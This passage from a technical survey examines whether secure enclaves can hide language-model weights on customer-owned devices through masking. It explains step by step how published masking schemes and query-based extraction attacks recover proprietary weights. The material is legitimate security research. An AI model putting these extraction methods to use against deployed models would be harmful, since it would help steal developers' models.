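No one knows how hard the worst matrices are. The usual assumption is the *online matrix-vector multiplication* (OMv) conjecture, which Henzinger, Krinninger, Nanongkai and Saranurak proposed in 2015. *Lower Bounds for Structured OMv, APSP, and Triangle Detection* (Abboud, Akmal and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as follows. An algorithm receives an n-by-n matrix of zeros and ones and can take any polynomial amount of time to prepare it. Then n vectors of zeros and ones arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must output each product before it sees the next vector. The products are Boolean, so an output entry is 1 if the vector and the corresponding row of the matrix both have a 1 in at least one position, and 0 otherwise. Schoolbook multiplication takes n² steps per vector, or n³ for all n vectors. The conjecture is that no algorithm can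 process all the vectors in n^(3−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0, even if it can make random choices and has a small chance of error.

The OMv conjecture is about zeros and ones, but it carries over to the arithmetic of masks. Suppose we treat the zeros and ones as numbers modulo a prime p larger than n. Each entry of the ordinary product counts matching ones. This count is at most n, so it cannot wrap around, and the Boolean answer is 1 exactly when the count is not zero. A fast method modulo p would therefore also solve the Boolean problem quickly. Slalom's prime, about 16.8 million, is large enough for a dimension of 14,336. Together with the result of Couteau and colleagues, this means that if the OMv conjecture is true, no preparation of a uniformly random R can reduce the time to compute xR from n² to n^(2−ε).

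This statement is about growth as n increases, so it does not determine the work needed for any one matrix. It also allows speedups by factors that grow more slowly than every positive power of n. *Faster Online Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2016) gives such a speedup. Its algorithm divides the n³ total by 2 raised to a constant times √(log n), a factor that grows faster than any power of log n.

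Lookup tables are a more practical trick, but they help mainly when the numbers are small. For a matrix of zeros and ones, the enclave can take the rows in groups of eight and store the sum for each of the 256 ways of selecting rows from a group. Online, it fetches one stored sum per group instead of adding as many as eight rows. This cuts the work by up to a factor of eight but takes 32 times the memory. Modulo a 24-bit prime, a group of two rows has about 280 trillion possible pairs of multipliers, which is too many to store. The enclave could split each entry of x into its 24 bits and use the small tables on each bit, but this takes three additions for every entry of R, so the tables save nothing.

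Larger savings are possible for matrices with special structure. One measure of structure is the *VC-dimension*, the size of the largest set of columns in which the rows show every possible pattern of zeros and ones. Abboud and colleagues cite an algorithm that takes about n^(3−1/d) steps in total for matrices of VC-dimension d, and prove that, under the OMv conjecture, this is close to the best possible. A random matrix has a VC-dimension close to log₂ n, so the saving of n^(1/d) is a factor of about two, which the algorithm's logarithmic overheads cancel.

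#### What anyone has proved

Proofs that do not rest on a conjecture mostly use the *cell-probe model*, which counts how many memory cells an algorithm reads and treats all computation as free. Clifford, Grønlund and Larsen (2015), in *New Unconditional Hardness Results for Dynamic and Online Problems*, studied n-by-n matrices over a finite field with q elements. If the prepared data fills S cells of w bits each, the number of cells read for each vector is at least a constant times the smaller of

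n log q / log(Sw / (n² log q)) and n² log q / w.

The right-hand quantity is the number of reads needed to read the entire matrix. The left-hand quantity is usually smaller, and it shrinks as the enclave stores more data. If the enclave stores a small multiple of the matrix's size, the left-hand quantity is roughly n log q. For n = 4,096 and Slalom's prime, that is about 98,000 reads, ignoring the unknown constant, while the matrix has 16.8 million entries.

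The bound holds on average over random matrices and vectors, so it applies to a truly random R. It holds even for methods that nearly always give a wrong answer. An input mask needs only about 2n operations, so for large fields and modest storage the bound proves that a random weight mask needs more. It is still far from proving that the enclave needs n² steps, though as q grows towards 2ⁿ it does reach the number of steps needed to read the whole matrix. Clifford and colleagues conclude that any method that beats n² has to exploit the field being small, as lookup tables do.

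Known techniques cannot prove a much larger lower bound, because the bounds they give are at most the logarithm of the number of possible queries, which here is n log q. For zeros and ones that is only n, whereas the conjectured time per vector is n². Counting memory reads can never prove the conjecture in that case, so if the OMv problem is hard, the difficulty is in the computation. This is because *Faster Online Matrix-Vector Multiplication* gives a data structure that reads only about n^(7/4)/√w cells per vector, which for large n is far fewer than the matrix occupies. At n = 4,096 with 64-bit cells, the formula gives 262,144 reads, the same as the number of cells in the matrix, so the advantage appears only for larger n.

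#### After October 2026

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two of the best-known hypotheses in the same family as the OMv conjecture. One was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The other was about all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the distance between every pair of points in a network. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, which lowered the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths.

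The same paper refutes three variants of the OMv conjecture, called the "hinted" versions, for very thin matrices. In one of them, the algorithm first receives a list of n candidate vectors and later learns which is the actual one. The enclave rarely has such a list. It does in the first layer of many language models, where x is one of a fixed set of vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The enclave could tabulate xR for all of these vectors, but it could tabulate xW just as easily.

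Alman and Vassilevska Williams restate the plain OMv conjecture and do not refute it. Abboud and colleagues still relied on it in November 2026, as did *Partially Dynamic Algorithms for Single-Source Temporal Paths* (2026). But the conjecture deserves less confidence than it did a year earlier. The main evidence for it is that many people have looked for a faster algorithm without finding one, which was also true of 3SUM and shortest paths for decades.

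A slightly faster OMv algorithm would barely help weight masks. If the OMv exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995, the computation per vector would drop by a factor of n^0.0005, or about half a percent at n = 14,336, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the hidden constants in their own algorithms as enormous. A weight mask would need a 3,200-fold improvement to match an input mask. By the argument with W + M and M, a much better algorithm would also speed up xW inside the enclave. That argument assumes that the enclave starts from a random R and then looks for a fast way to multiply by it. It would not apply if the enclave started from a secret shortcut and built a matrix around it that only looks random, but secrecy would then rest on a computational assumption.

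## What do repeated queries reveal when the weights are masked?

If an enclave could remove a weight mask with little computation, the accelerator could hold only W + R or some other disguised version of W, and reading its memory would reveal little to the device owner. But the owner can run the model as often as they like. Unlike an input, which appears in only one query, W stays the same, so anything a query reveals about it adds to what earlier queries revealed. The owner can compare differently masked copies of W, and can also gather information from unmasked activations, input masks that the enclave reuses, and the model's answers.

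### Activations in the clear

When the accelerator holds W + R and receives a plain activation x, the enclave recovers xW, applies the non-linear step and sends the result to the next layer. If that result is also unmasked, the adversary sees the layer's input and roughly its output. The relation between them depends only on W, however well R hides the stored matrix.

In the Slalom example, two masked vectors and their results were enough to solve for the two-by-two matrix W. Plain activations work just as well. Without a non-linear step, (3, 4) with its result (1, 8) and (1, 2) with its result (5, 7) give the same W.

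For a layer with n inputs, let X be the matrix whose rows are n linearly independent activations, and let Y hold the corresponding results. Then XW = Y, so

W = X⁻¹Y.

Recovering the 14,336-row matrix from Llama-3-8B therefore takes 14,336 linearly independent activations. Each token supplies one activation, so a text of roughly 10,000 words could be enough. If some activations depend on others, the adversary does not recover all of W but still learns how W acts on every linear combination of them.

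A non-linear step slows the recovery of W but doesn't prevent it. If the step replaces negative values with zero, each positive entry still gives an exact equation for one column of W, but each zero gives only an inequality, so the adversary needs more queries.

Masking either x or xW removes these equations. A designer could therefore try masking only every other activation, which would leave two layers and a non-linear step between the vectors the adversary can read. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) studies almost exactly this situation. A feed-forward block, which makes up a large part of a transformer, multiplies by one matrix, applies a smooth non-linear function to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix. Hasan and Vassilev assume the adversary can choose the vector entering the block and read the vector leaving it,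 but sees nothing in between. They mention split inference, where separate machines or chips run parts of one model, as a case where someone might have this access.

Hasan and Vassilev's method measures how the block's output curves as its input changes. The two matrix multiplications are linear, so all the curvature comes from the units between them, and each unit's output curves only along the direction of its incoming weights. The curvature of each block output is therefore a different mixture of the same hidden directions, and an optimisation program can separate them given enough mixtures. On small image transformers, 8,193 queries to one block recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity to the true ones of 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the non-linear function, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hasan and Vassilev then fitted the block's remaining weights and put the copy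 into the original classifier, which gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise made the attack less accurate at first, but it recovered most of its accuracy when they measured the curvature over larger steps.

The adversary needs 2d² + 1 queries for an input of d entries, which is why these blocks had only 64 entries. At Llama-3-8B's width of 4,096, the same formula gives about 34 million queries. The adversary must also choose the inputs, so recording ordinary traffic is not enough. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that activations can be left readable because a non-linear step separates them.

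A scheme that hides weights must therefore also hide the activations on both sides of every layer. Hiding inputs does not require hiding the weights, and Slalom, for example, hides the inputs but leaves W readable.

### TransLinkGuard and its one-time masks

If activations need masks, Slalom's single-use masks are the obvious choice. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) combined such masks with disguised weights to protect language models on customers' devices.

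TransLinkGuard disguises a weight matrix by putting its rows in a secret order. In the product xW, each entry of x multiplies the corresponding row of W, so the product does not change if the enclave puts the entries of x in the same secret order. In the example, the accelerator would store the rows as (7, 1) and (2, 5), the enclave would send (4, 3) instead of (3, 4), and the result would still be (1, 8). Reordering a vector takes almost no computation, and a vector of 4,096 entries has 4,096! possible orders, far too many to try.

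However, the accelerator has already seen some of these activations in their normal order, because it computed them. An adversary who saw (3, 4) go into the enclave and (4, 3) come out would know the order. So the enclave adds a random mask m before reordering. With m = (6, 9), the vector x + m is (9, 2), and the enclave sends (2, 9). The accelerator returns (10, 3), and the enclave subtracts mW = (9, 6) to get (1, 8).

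The arithmetic is the same as Slalom's, but here the mask hides the order of the matrix's rows, which is the only thing about the matrix that the adversary does not already have. Anyone who learns the order can put the rows back in place and recover the weights.

Li and colleagues call m a one-time pad and say that either the model's provider or the enclave can compute mW offline. They report that the enclave does less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic during a query. This figure excludes the offline work.

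### A fixed stock of noise

Every token needs a new mask m in every layer, and each mask needs its own product mW. Saini and colleagues considered the case where the enclave has to compute these products while the user waits. Each one then requires a full multiplication by W.

A much cheaper way is to prepare a small stock once. When the device starts up, the enclave draws K secret noise vectors n₁, …, n_K and stores them with their effects n₁W, …, n_KW. For each query it draws fresh random coefficients α₁, …, α_K and computes

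m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K and mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_KW).

The mask changes each time, and the enclave never multiplies by W again. The saving is very large on Llama-3-8B with K = 10.

| | New noise for each query | Stock of ten noise vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave memory per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Enclave time per layer | over 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Time to first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
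| Throughput with eight prompts at once | 0.5 tokens/s | 18.6 tokens/s |

A user might wait four seconds for an answer to begin, but not three minutes. Saini and colleagues argue that this difference leads designers to use a stock once models are as large as current language models.

#### Why the stock runs out

Changing the coefficients does not make a mask entirely new, because the enclave builds every mask by combining the same K vectors. All the masks therefore lie in one K-dimensional space, however many the enclave makes.

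With two entries and K = 1 the problem is easy to see. Suppose the stock contains only (6, 9), so that every mask is a multiple of it. After the enclave swaps the entries, the masks that reach the accelerator are multiples of (9, 6). For each of these, six times the first entry minus nine times the second is zero. The same combination of a whole masked vector therefore cancels the mask and leaves only a trace of the activation. If x = (3, 4), the accelerator might receive (2, 9) in one query and (0, 4) in another. Modulo 11,

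6×2 − 9×9 = 8 and 6×0 − 9×4 = 8.

The coefficient has no effect. The value 8 comes from (4, 3), whereas the unswapped (3, 4) would have given 4, so the adversary knows that the enclave swapped the entries.

This assumes that the adversary knows the space of masks, which the enclave keeps secret. But the adversary can learn it by repeating a query. Subtracting one masked vector from the other cancels the activation, which is the same both times, and leaves a combination of stock vectors. In the example, (2, 9) − (0, 4) = (2, 5), which is ten times (9, 6) modulo 11. With a larger stock, K differences almost always suffice to recover the whole space, because the coefficients are random numbers modulo a large prime and each difference is therefore very likely to add a new direction until there are K.

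With ten noise vectors and activations of 14,336 entries, the masks cover ten dimensions and leave the other 14,326 exposed. Carnival's masks have the same weakness, and its list of vectors is public, so the adversary does not have to discover the space they span.

A larger stock of noise vectors only takes longer to exhaust. An enclave with 128 MB has room for about 56 noise vectors per layer in Llama-3-8B, and fewer if it stores anything else. Covering the whole space would require 14,336 vectors. Storing them and their effects would take about 1 GB for this one matrix, and combining them would take 4.5 times as many multiplications as computing xW directly.

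Combining a random selection from the stock each time doesn't help either, because the resulting mask is still in the same space. The adversary just needs more observations to see all of that space. Saini and colleagues tested both changes, and their attack still succeeded every time.

#### What the tests showed

Saini and colleagues set K = 10 and found that the attack always worked with ten observations of the noise and never with fewer. Recovering the secret order for one layer on a single processor thread took about 6.2 minutes for Llama-3-8B, 14.3 for Gemma 3 27B, 25.4 for Llama-3-70B and 101 for Llama-3.1-405B. At that rate, all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B would take a little over three hours.

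The reconstructed Llama-3-8B scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens a second instead of 18 because it no longer needed an enclave.

These attacks were on simulated protocols, not on a product or the original TransLinkGuard code. The simulation also added a fixed set of masks, which Li and colleagues do not mention; they describe masks that the enclave uses once. The tests therefore show that a version of TransLinkGuard with this shortcut is broken. The case against the published design is that it would be too slow without the shortcut. The simulated adversary could also feed chosen vectors to the enclave. An enclave might notice strange inputs and stop answering, but Saini and colleagues point out that this would leave the flaw in place.

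Soter, a published system, does use a fixed stock of vectors, but for a different purpose, which is to catch a GPU that returns false results. It mixes test vectors with known answers into the data it sends to the GPU. According to Saini and colleagues, it builds all its tests from ten fixed vectors. In their simulation, an adversary could learn to recognise the tests just by watching the traffic, then answer those correctly and falsify everything else.

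#### Paying for single-use masks

Using each mask only once, as Slalom does, solves this problem, but the multiplications still have to be done somewhere. If the enclave does them in idle time at the measured speed, preparing for a thousand tokens takes about 37 minutes. That may be acceptable for a device that answers a few questions a day.

Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could prepare the masks and send them to the enclave. For Llama-3-8B, the unmasking terms for this one matrix come to 4,096 numbers per layer for each token. Over 32 layers, that is about half a megabyte per token, or half a gigabyte per thousand tokens. The device would also need a network connection, and customers often run a model locally to avoid needing one.

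### Learning from the answers alone

Even if everything inside the machine is perfectly hidden, its owner can still send queries and read the answers. If the model were a single linear layer that returned its full output, the owner could recover W by collecting x and xW for enough inputs. No mask could prevent this, because the owner is entitled to both x and xW.

Real networks have many layers, and the owner sees only the input and the final output. The non-linear steps make recovery harder, but they also reveal information about the weights. In a network whose units replace negative values with zero, the output is a linear function of the input as long as the same units are on. When one unit switches on or off, the slope of the output changes in proportion to that unit's weights. For instance, a unit that contributes 2 × max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) adds (6, −2) to the slope when it is on and nothing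 when it is off, which shows that its weights are in the ratio 3 to −1. Their overall size remains unknown, but this does not matter, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

The change in slope does not show which side of the switch is "on", because the other units also contribute to the slope. This uncertainty about signs limited the method for several years.

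#### From 2020 to 2025

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters from about three million queries in less than an hour. The time needed to find the signs of the weights grew exponentially with the number of units, so the method suited only small networks with at most about three layers.

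In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the signs in polynomial time and reported results for a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. But they assumed that the adversary already knew the size of every weight. The 2020 method for finding those sizes did not work in practice beyond the third layer, so no one could have extracted this network from queries alone.

Liu and colleagues fixed the recovery of sizes in deeper layers and ran the first attack that recovers weights from queries in polynomial time without such help. They recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers. But each hidden layer had only eight units, and the copy closely matched the original on 73% of the input space. Their adversary also sees the network's raw output in 64-bit precision.

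#### Only a label

An enclave can reveal less by returning only the most likely class and keeping the confidence scores inside, as *Amulet* does. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed that labels alone can still reveal weights. The adversary looks for inputs where the label is about to change. These inputs form a boundary that bends where a hidden unit switches.

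The attack's main target was LeNet-5, a small image network with a 1990s design. The attack recovered the network's two convolutional layers, which have about 2,600 parameters, with an error below one part in ten billion. This took about 2.1 billion queries and 12.65 hours. An earlier attack on the same layers that could read the raw outputs needed about 164 million queries. Withholding those outputs therefore increased the number of queries about 13-fold, which is useful but far from enough to prevent the attack.

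Making two billion queries to a cloud service would be expensive and easy to notice, but someone querying a device they own is limited by how fast it can answer.

#### A transformer block

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 3 December 2026) reports the largest extraction on record of a complete part of a language model. The attack recovered everything in a transformer block that affects its output: the attention mechanism, the feed-forward network and the normalisation steps around them. The largest block tested had 1,049,088 parameters and was 256 entries wide. At this width, the attack needed between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter, or fewer than half a million queries. It can use fewer queries than parameters because each answer contains 256 numbers.

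Earlier attacks on transformers mostly relied on high-precision arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues tested theirs on blocks using the 16-bit formats common in language models, and the copy's output differed from the original's by less than 1%. Enclave schemes therefore can't count on rounding to hide the fine detail that such attacks depend on.

The target was still much easier than a deployed model. Zheng and colleagues made up the weights, told the adversary the architecture, and let it send any vector to the block and read the output vector. A language model's user sends tokens and receives words, with dozens of much wider blocks in between. The result is more relevant to a scheme that hides the inside of each block but leaves the activations between blocks readable. An adversary who could also choose those activations would have the kind of access this attack assumes.

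#### Language models in commercial use

Repeated queries to full-size language models have so far revealed only parts of the last layer. That layer multiplies an activation of d entries by a matrix to produce a score for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. Since d is a few thousand and v is often over 100,000, the lists of scores all lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the v-dimensional space. About d lists are enough to determine this subspace and therefore d, the model's width.

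In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) examined what it would take to learn more about the last layer. Just before that layer, a normalisation step gives every activation nearly the same length, which places them all on a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid, so an adversary who works out the ellipsoid's shape learns how the layer stretches and rotates. Finlayson and colleagues credit this method to a 2024 paper by Carlini and others. An ellipsoid in d dimensions has about d²/2 unknowns, and the adversary needs that many lists of scores to find them.

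Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, at OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, the smallest generative model on offer, over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's rates. The computation is a bigger obstacle because its running time grows with the sixth power of d. Extrapolating from small cases gives thousands of years for the 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn against taking that extrapolation too literally and cannot rule out a faster method.

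The prices do not protect a model on the owner's device. An attack on Llama-3-8B would need about 8.4 million lists of scores. At the 18.6 tokens a second that Saini and colleagues measured, the device would produce them in a little over five days, if the enclave released the scores at all. The computation is the obstacle, and these figures cover only one of the model's many layers. No one has recovered the full weights of a large language model from its answers.

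An owner may not need the weights. They can use the answers to train a substitute that behaves similarly, and no mask prevents that either.

### No more than black-box access

At best, a masking scheme can therefore limit an attacker to what black-box queries reveal. Li and colleagues say they aim to make an attacker with access to the weights no more capable than one who can only send queries. *Amulet* assumes the adversary can send any number of queries of any kind, and aims to ensure that attackers "cannot gain knowledge beyond what pure black-box access permits".

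The definition of perfect secrecy can express this with one change. Instead of comparing any two models, compare two models F and F′ of the same shape that give the same answers to all the queries q₁, …, q_N that the adversary has made. For every possible view v, the scheme must satisfy

Pr[view = v | model = F] = Pr[view = v | model = F′] whenever F(qᵢ) = F′(qᵢ) for all i.

For computational secrecy, it is enough that no efficient program can tell the two views apart.

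How much protection this gives depends on the model. For a single linear layer that returns its full output, n independent queries determine W. That leaves no second model to compare, so a scheme could reveal W without violating the condition. The condition protects the weights of a large language model much more if the model returns only text, because a great many different sets of weights fit any realistic number of answers.

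Li and colleagues measured how well an attacker with black-box access and little data could copy a model. The attacker trained a substitute using less than 1% of the training examples. LLaMA2-7B scored 42.68% on GSM8K, while its substitute scored 1.04%. On an easier task, judging whether a film review is positive, a smaller model scored 94.03% and its substitute scored 75.80%. The designer can make black-box attacks harder still by returning words instead of scores or by having the enclave limit the number of queries, though both also restrict honest users.

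Li and colleagues then gave the same attacker the reordered weights as well. Averaged over all their models and tasks, the resulting substitutes were 1.01 times as accurate as the black-box ones. The scheme therefore appears to meet the standard, but the test covers only an attacker who copies the stored weights and retrains, without examining the masks. The test would have given the same result for a version with a stock of ten noise vectors, even though an attacker can recover a layer of Llama-3-8B from that version in about six minutes.

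## Can a weight mask be cheap to remove and still hide the weights?

A dense random mask hides the weights but saves the enclave no work. Designers therefore use *structured masks*, whose special form lets the enclave remove them with little computation. Zhou and colleagues found that seven published schemes rely on four kinds: reordering the columns of W, rescaling them, changing a few entries, or adding a matrix of low *rank*. A matrix has rank r if all its columns are combinations of the same r columns.

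The table compares the enclave's work for the 14,336-by-4,096 matrix from Llama-3-8B. The accelerator multiplies x by the matrix it stores and returns the vector y.

| Mask | Stored matrix | How the enclave recovers xW | Enclave's work per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column permutation | WΠ | yΠ⁻¹ | reordering only |
| Column scaling | WD | yD⁻¹ | 4,096 divisions |
| Sparse addition | W + S | y − xS | about 1,200 multiplications if 0.002% of entries change |
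| Low-rank addition | W + L, with L = ABᵀ | y − (xA)Bᵀ | 18,432 multiplications for each unit of rank |
| Dense random mask | W + R | y − xR | 58.7 million multiplications |

Π reorders columns, D holds one scale factor per column, S is zero almost everywhere, and A and B have r columns each. (Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns exchanged.) To remove the low-rank mask, the enclave first computes xA, which has only r numbers, so when r = 1, removing the mask takes about as much computation as removing an input mask.

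### What each mask leaves visible

Structured masks do not need modular arithmetic, so this example uses ordinary numbers. W again has rows (2, 5) and (7, 1), and x = (3, 4) gives xW = (34, 19).

If the enclave swaps the columns, the accelerator stores the rows (5, 2) and (1, 7) and returns (19, 34), which the enclave swaps back. This hides the order of the weights but not their values. TransLinkGuard works this way, reordering the rows of some matrices and the columns of others.

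The enclave might rescale the weights by multiplying the columns by 3 and 5. The accelerator then stores the rows (6, 25) and (21, 5) and returns (102, 95), which the enclave divides by 3 and 5 to get (34, 19). The column (2, 7) has become (6, 21), which is three times as long but points in the same direction because its entries are still in the ratio 2 to 7. Soter uses one secret factor for a whole layer and changes it periodically. TSQP, a scheme for networks with low-precision weights, keeps the scale factors in the enclave and also retrains the model to make its weights look less like public ones.

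A sparse mask might add 4 to only the top-left weight. The accelerator returns (46, 19), and the enclave subtracts 3 × 4 = 12 from the first entry. NNSplitter changes about one weight in 50,000 and keeps the original values in the enclave. It picks weights that strongly affect the output, so the masked model gives useless answers. However, an attacker can still read the other 99.998% of the weights.

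A low-rank mask changes every entry. Xiong, Sun and colleagues proposed one in *LoRO* in 2025 because they had found that existing masks left statistical traces of the weights. They reported that LoRO slowed inference 1.49-fold, compared with 112-fold for running the whole model in the enclave. In the example, the mask L could have two identical rows, (3, 1). The accelerator would then store (5, 6) and (10, 2) and return (55, 26), and the enclave would subtract xL = (21, 7).

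None of the original weights remains in the stored matrix. But since the two rows of L are identical, subtracting one stored row from the other cancels the mask:

(5, 6) − (10, 2) = (−5, 4) = (2, 5) − (7, 1).

A mask of rank r changes the columns of the weight matrix only within a single r-dimensional subspace, so the part of each column outside that subspace stays exposed. The masks that Saini and colleagues broke had the same weakness. The enclave made them by combining noise from a fixed stock.

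### Matching columns to a public model

A secret order protects the weights less well when attackers have some idea what each column should look like. They often do, because many developers fine-tune a public model, which hardly changes the directions of the columns. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Game of Arrows* using *cosine distance*, which is 0 for two columns that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. The average distance from a fine-tuned column to its public original was 0.0006, compared with 0.80 to the second-closest public column and 0.995 to a random one.

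An attacker can therefore match each masked column to the public column that points the same way, then move the masked column back to its original position. Rescaling does not interfere with this matching. The attacker estimates the scale factor by comparing the lengths of the two columns, then corrects the remaining errors by training on a little labelled data. Wang and colleagues tried this on five schemes, including Soter, TSQP and TransLinkGuard. The resulting copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies made without the masked weights, compared with 1.70 times for copies made with completely unprotected weights.

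The same paper proposed a defence called ArrowCloak, which changes the directions too. It rescales each column wᵢ and adds a multiple of one secret vector v:

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv.

ArrowCloak uses a low-rank mask with r = 1. It adds a multiple of a vector v to each column of the weight matrix W, then shuffles the columns. The vector v is a secret combination of W's columns. For each query x, the enclave computes the single number xv and subtracts the right multiple of it from each output. ArrowCloak was 2.83 times as fast as running the whole model in an SGX enclave, and it reduced the column-matching attack's success to nearly that of an attacker with no access to the masked weights.

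### Piling up masks

ArrowCloak combines three of the four masks, so a designer might hope that a longer combination would be safer. Zhou and colleagues proved that any sequence of the four, in any order and with any number of repeats, is equivalent to

(W + S + L)DΠ.

The proof needs only a few rules. Two reorderings in a row amount to one reordering, and two rescalings to one rescaling. A reordering and a rescaling can trade places if each scale factor moves with its column. An added mask can move past a rescaling, because

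(W + L)D = WD + LD,

and LD has no higher rank than L. In the same way, SD has no more non-zero entries than S. Finally, two low-rank masks add up to one whose rank is at most the sum of theirs, and two sparse masks add up to another sparse mask. (ArrowCloak is the case where S = 0 and L has rank one.)

Stacking twenty masks therefore produces one reordering Π, one rescaling D, and a larger S and L. The larger S and L can hide more, but they also take the enclave more work to remove. As long as removing them takes little computation, most of each column's direction survives. Π moves the column, D stretches or shrinks it, S changes a few of its entries, and L shifts it within a small space. None of these operations mixes one column with another in a way that differs from column to column.

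### A fresh mask on an old secret

Many schemes refresh their weight masks, as Slalom does its input masks, so that an attacker cannot collect observations under a single mask. But compare what the adversary sees after two rounds:

x₁ + r₁ and x₂ + r₂ for inputs,

W + L₁ and W + L₂ for weights.

A refreshed weight mask covers the same W each time, whereas a fresh input mask covers a new secret, so each refresh of the weight mask gives the adversary another view of W. A dense random mask would still hide W, because each new R contains as many new random numbers as the adversary sees. A new rank-one mask on the Llama matrix contains only 18,432 random numbers, while the adversary sees 58.7 million.

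For low-rank masks, the damage takes only a few lines to work out. Subtracting one view from the other gives

(W + L₁) − (W + L₂) = L₁ − L₂.

W has dropped out, and the columns of what remains reveal the space that the two masks occupy, which has at most 2r dimensions. Let P be the projection that removes everything in this space. Then

P(W + L₁) = PW,

so the adversary has all of W except 2r dimensions of each column. Two more views reveal a different space, with its own projection Q, and so give QW. The two spaces almost certainly have no direction in common, provided that 4r is no larger than the number of entries in a column. Whatever P removes, Q therefore leaves some trace of, and PW and QW together determine W completely.

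As a special case, suppose each column has four entries, the first two masks change only the top two, and the next two masks change only the bottom two. The first pair of views then shows the bottom entries unmasked, and the second pair shows the top ones. The projections have the same effect for real masks, which don't line up with the entries so neatly.

Refreshing a sparse mask hides the weights no better. Anyone who compares two differently masked copies can find the entries that a mask changed, because those entries differ, and can usually identify the original values from a third copy.

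Zhou and colleagues conclude that rotating keys more often can make a model easier to steal. They infer this from the algebra, and their experiments do not vary the number of rotations. The conclusion applies to masks that are already weak, but those are the only masks an enclave can remove with little computation.

### How well the copies worked

Real schemes also reorder and rescale the columns between refreshes, so the attacker cannot just subtract one view from another. Zhou and colleagues built an attack called Collapse that first works out which columns correspond. It takes k columns from each of two views and counts the independent directions among the 2k vectors. If both sets come from the same k columns of W, the count is k + 2r, and each mismatch adds one. The attack swaps columns and recounts until all of them are paired. It then uses four views to remove the low-rank mask, matches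 the result to the public model, and trains on up to 1% of the task's data to correct the scale factors and the sparse changes.

With all four masks applied together to BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters, Collapse paired every column correctly between views and recovered the low-rank mask with 99.97% similarity. It also found over 99% of the entries that the sparse mask had changed.

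In the main test, Zhou and colleagues attacked the masks of NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, as well as the full combination (W + S + L)DΠ, across ten pairs of model and task. In every case the attacker also trained on the same small set of task data.

| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Masked weights, used as they are | 40–41% |
| Public base model only | 62.5% |
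| Weights recovered by Collapse | 90.0–90.6% |
| Original weights | 91.1% |

The top row helps explain why designers thought these masks were secure. An attacker who loads the masked weights into the network and trains from there does worse than one who ignores them, and several earlier papers used that attack as their main test. Yet the same masked weights contain nearly everything needed to make a copy about one percentage point short of the best possible one. Even the full combination reduced the average only to 90.0%.

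The experiments have limits. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, all the tasks were classification rather than text generation, and each accuracy figure comes from a single run. Zhou and colleagues also applied the masks to the matrices themselves and did not attack the complete systems. They kept the sparse mask fixed, as the published schemes do, and described a way to handle a refreshed mask but reported no measurements of it. The attacker also always knew the public model the developer had started from, so the results do not show how well the masks would protect a model trained from scratch, where the attacker has no such reference.

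Increasing model size alone is unlikely to make the schemes secure. A mask of fixed rank covers a smaller share of a longer column, so the algebraic attack gets easier as models grow.

### ArrowCloak from a single copy

A mask can still be unsafe even if it is never refreshed. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* described an attack on ArrowCloak that needs only one masked copy and the public base model, with no queries or labelled data.

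ArrowCloak's mask leaked the vector v that all the columns share. The mask adds a different multiple of v to each column, which changes the column's direction, so comparing it with public columns no longer works. But the added multiples are large, so the columns vary most along v, and an attacker can estimate it. On three models, the attack's estimate was off by at most 0.032 degrees. Once the attacker removes that direction from the columns, they again point almost the same way as their public originals.

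The attack correctly matched 99.92% to 100% of columns across six combinations of model and task. The three classifiers it rebuilt gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs, and their accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the originals'. A rebuilt model that outlines regions in medical images matched its original on 98.35% of its output. Rebuilt image generators were less exact, keeping the main subject but changing details such as backgrounds. Attacking all of BERT-Base took 11.5 seconds.

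#### The hardness argument

Wang and colleagues argued that ArrowCloak is secure because recovering the weights amounts to solving *learning with errors* (LWE), a problem about noisy equations that cryptographers believe to be hard. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* finds that this argument runs in the wrong direction. Showing that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE requires proving that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble an LWE equation. That doesn't show ArrowCloak is hard to break, because particular cases of a hard problem can be easy, as factoring 15 is.

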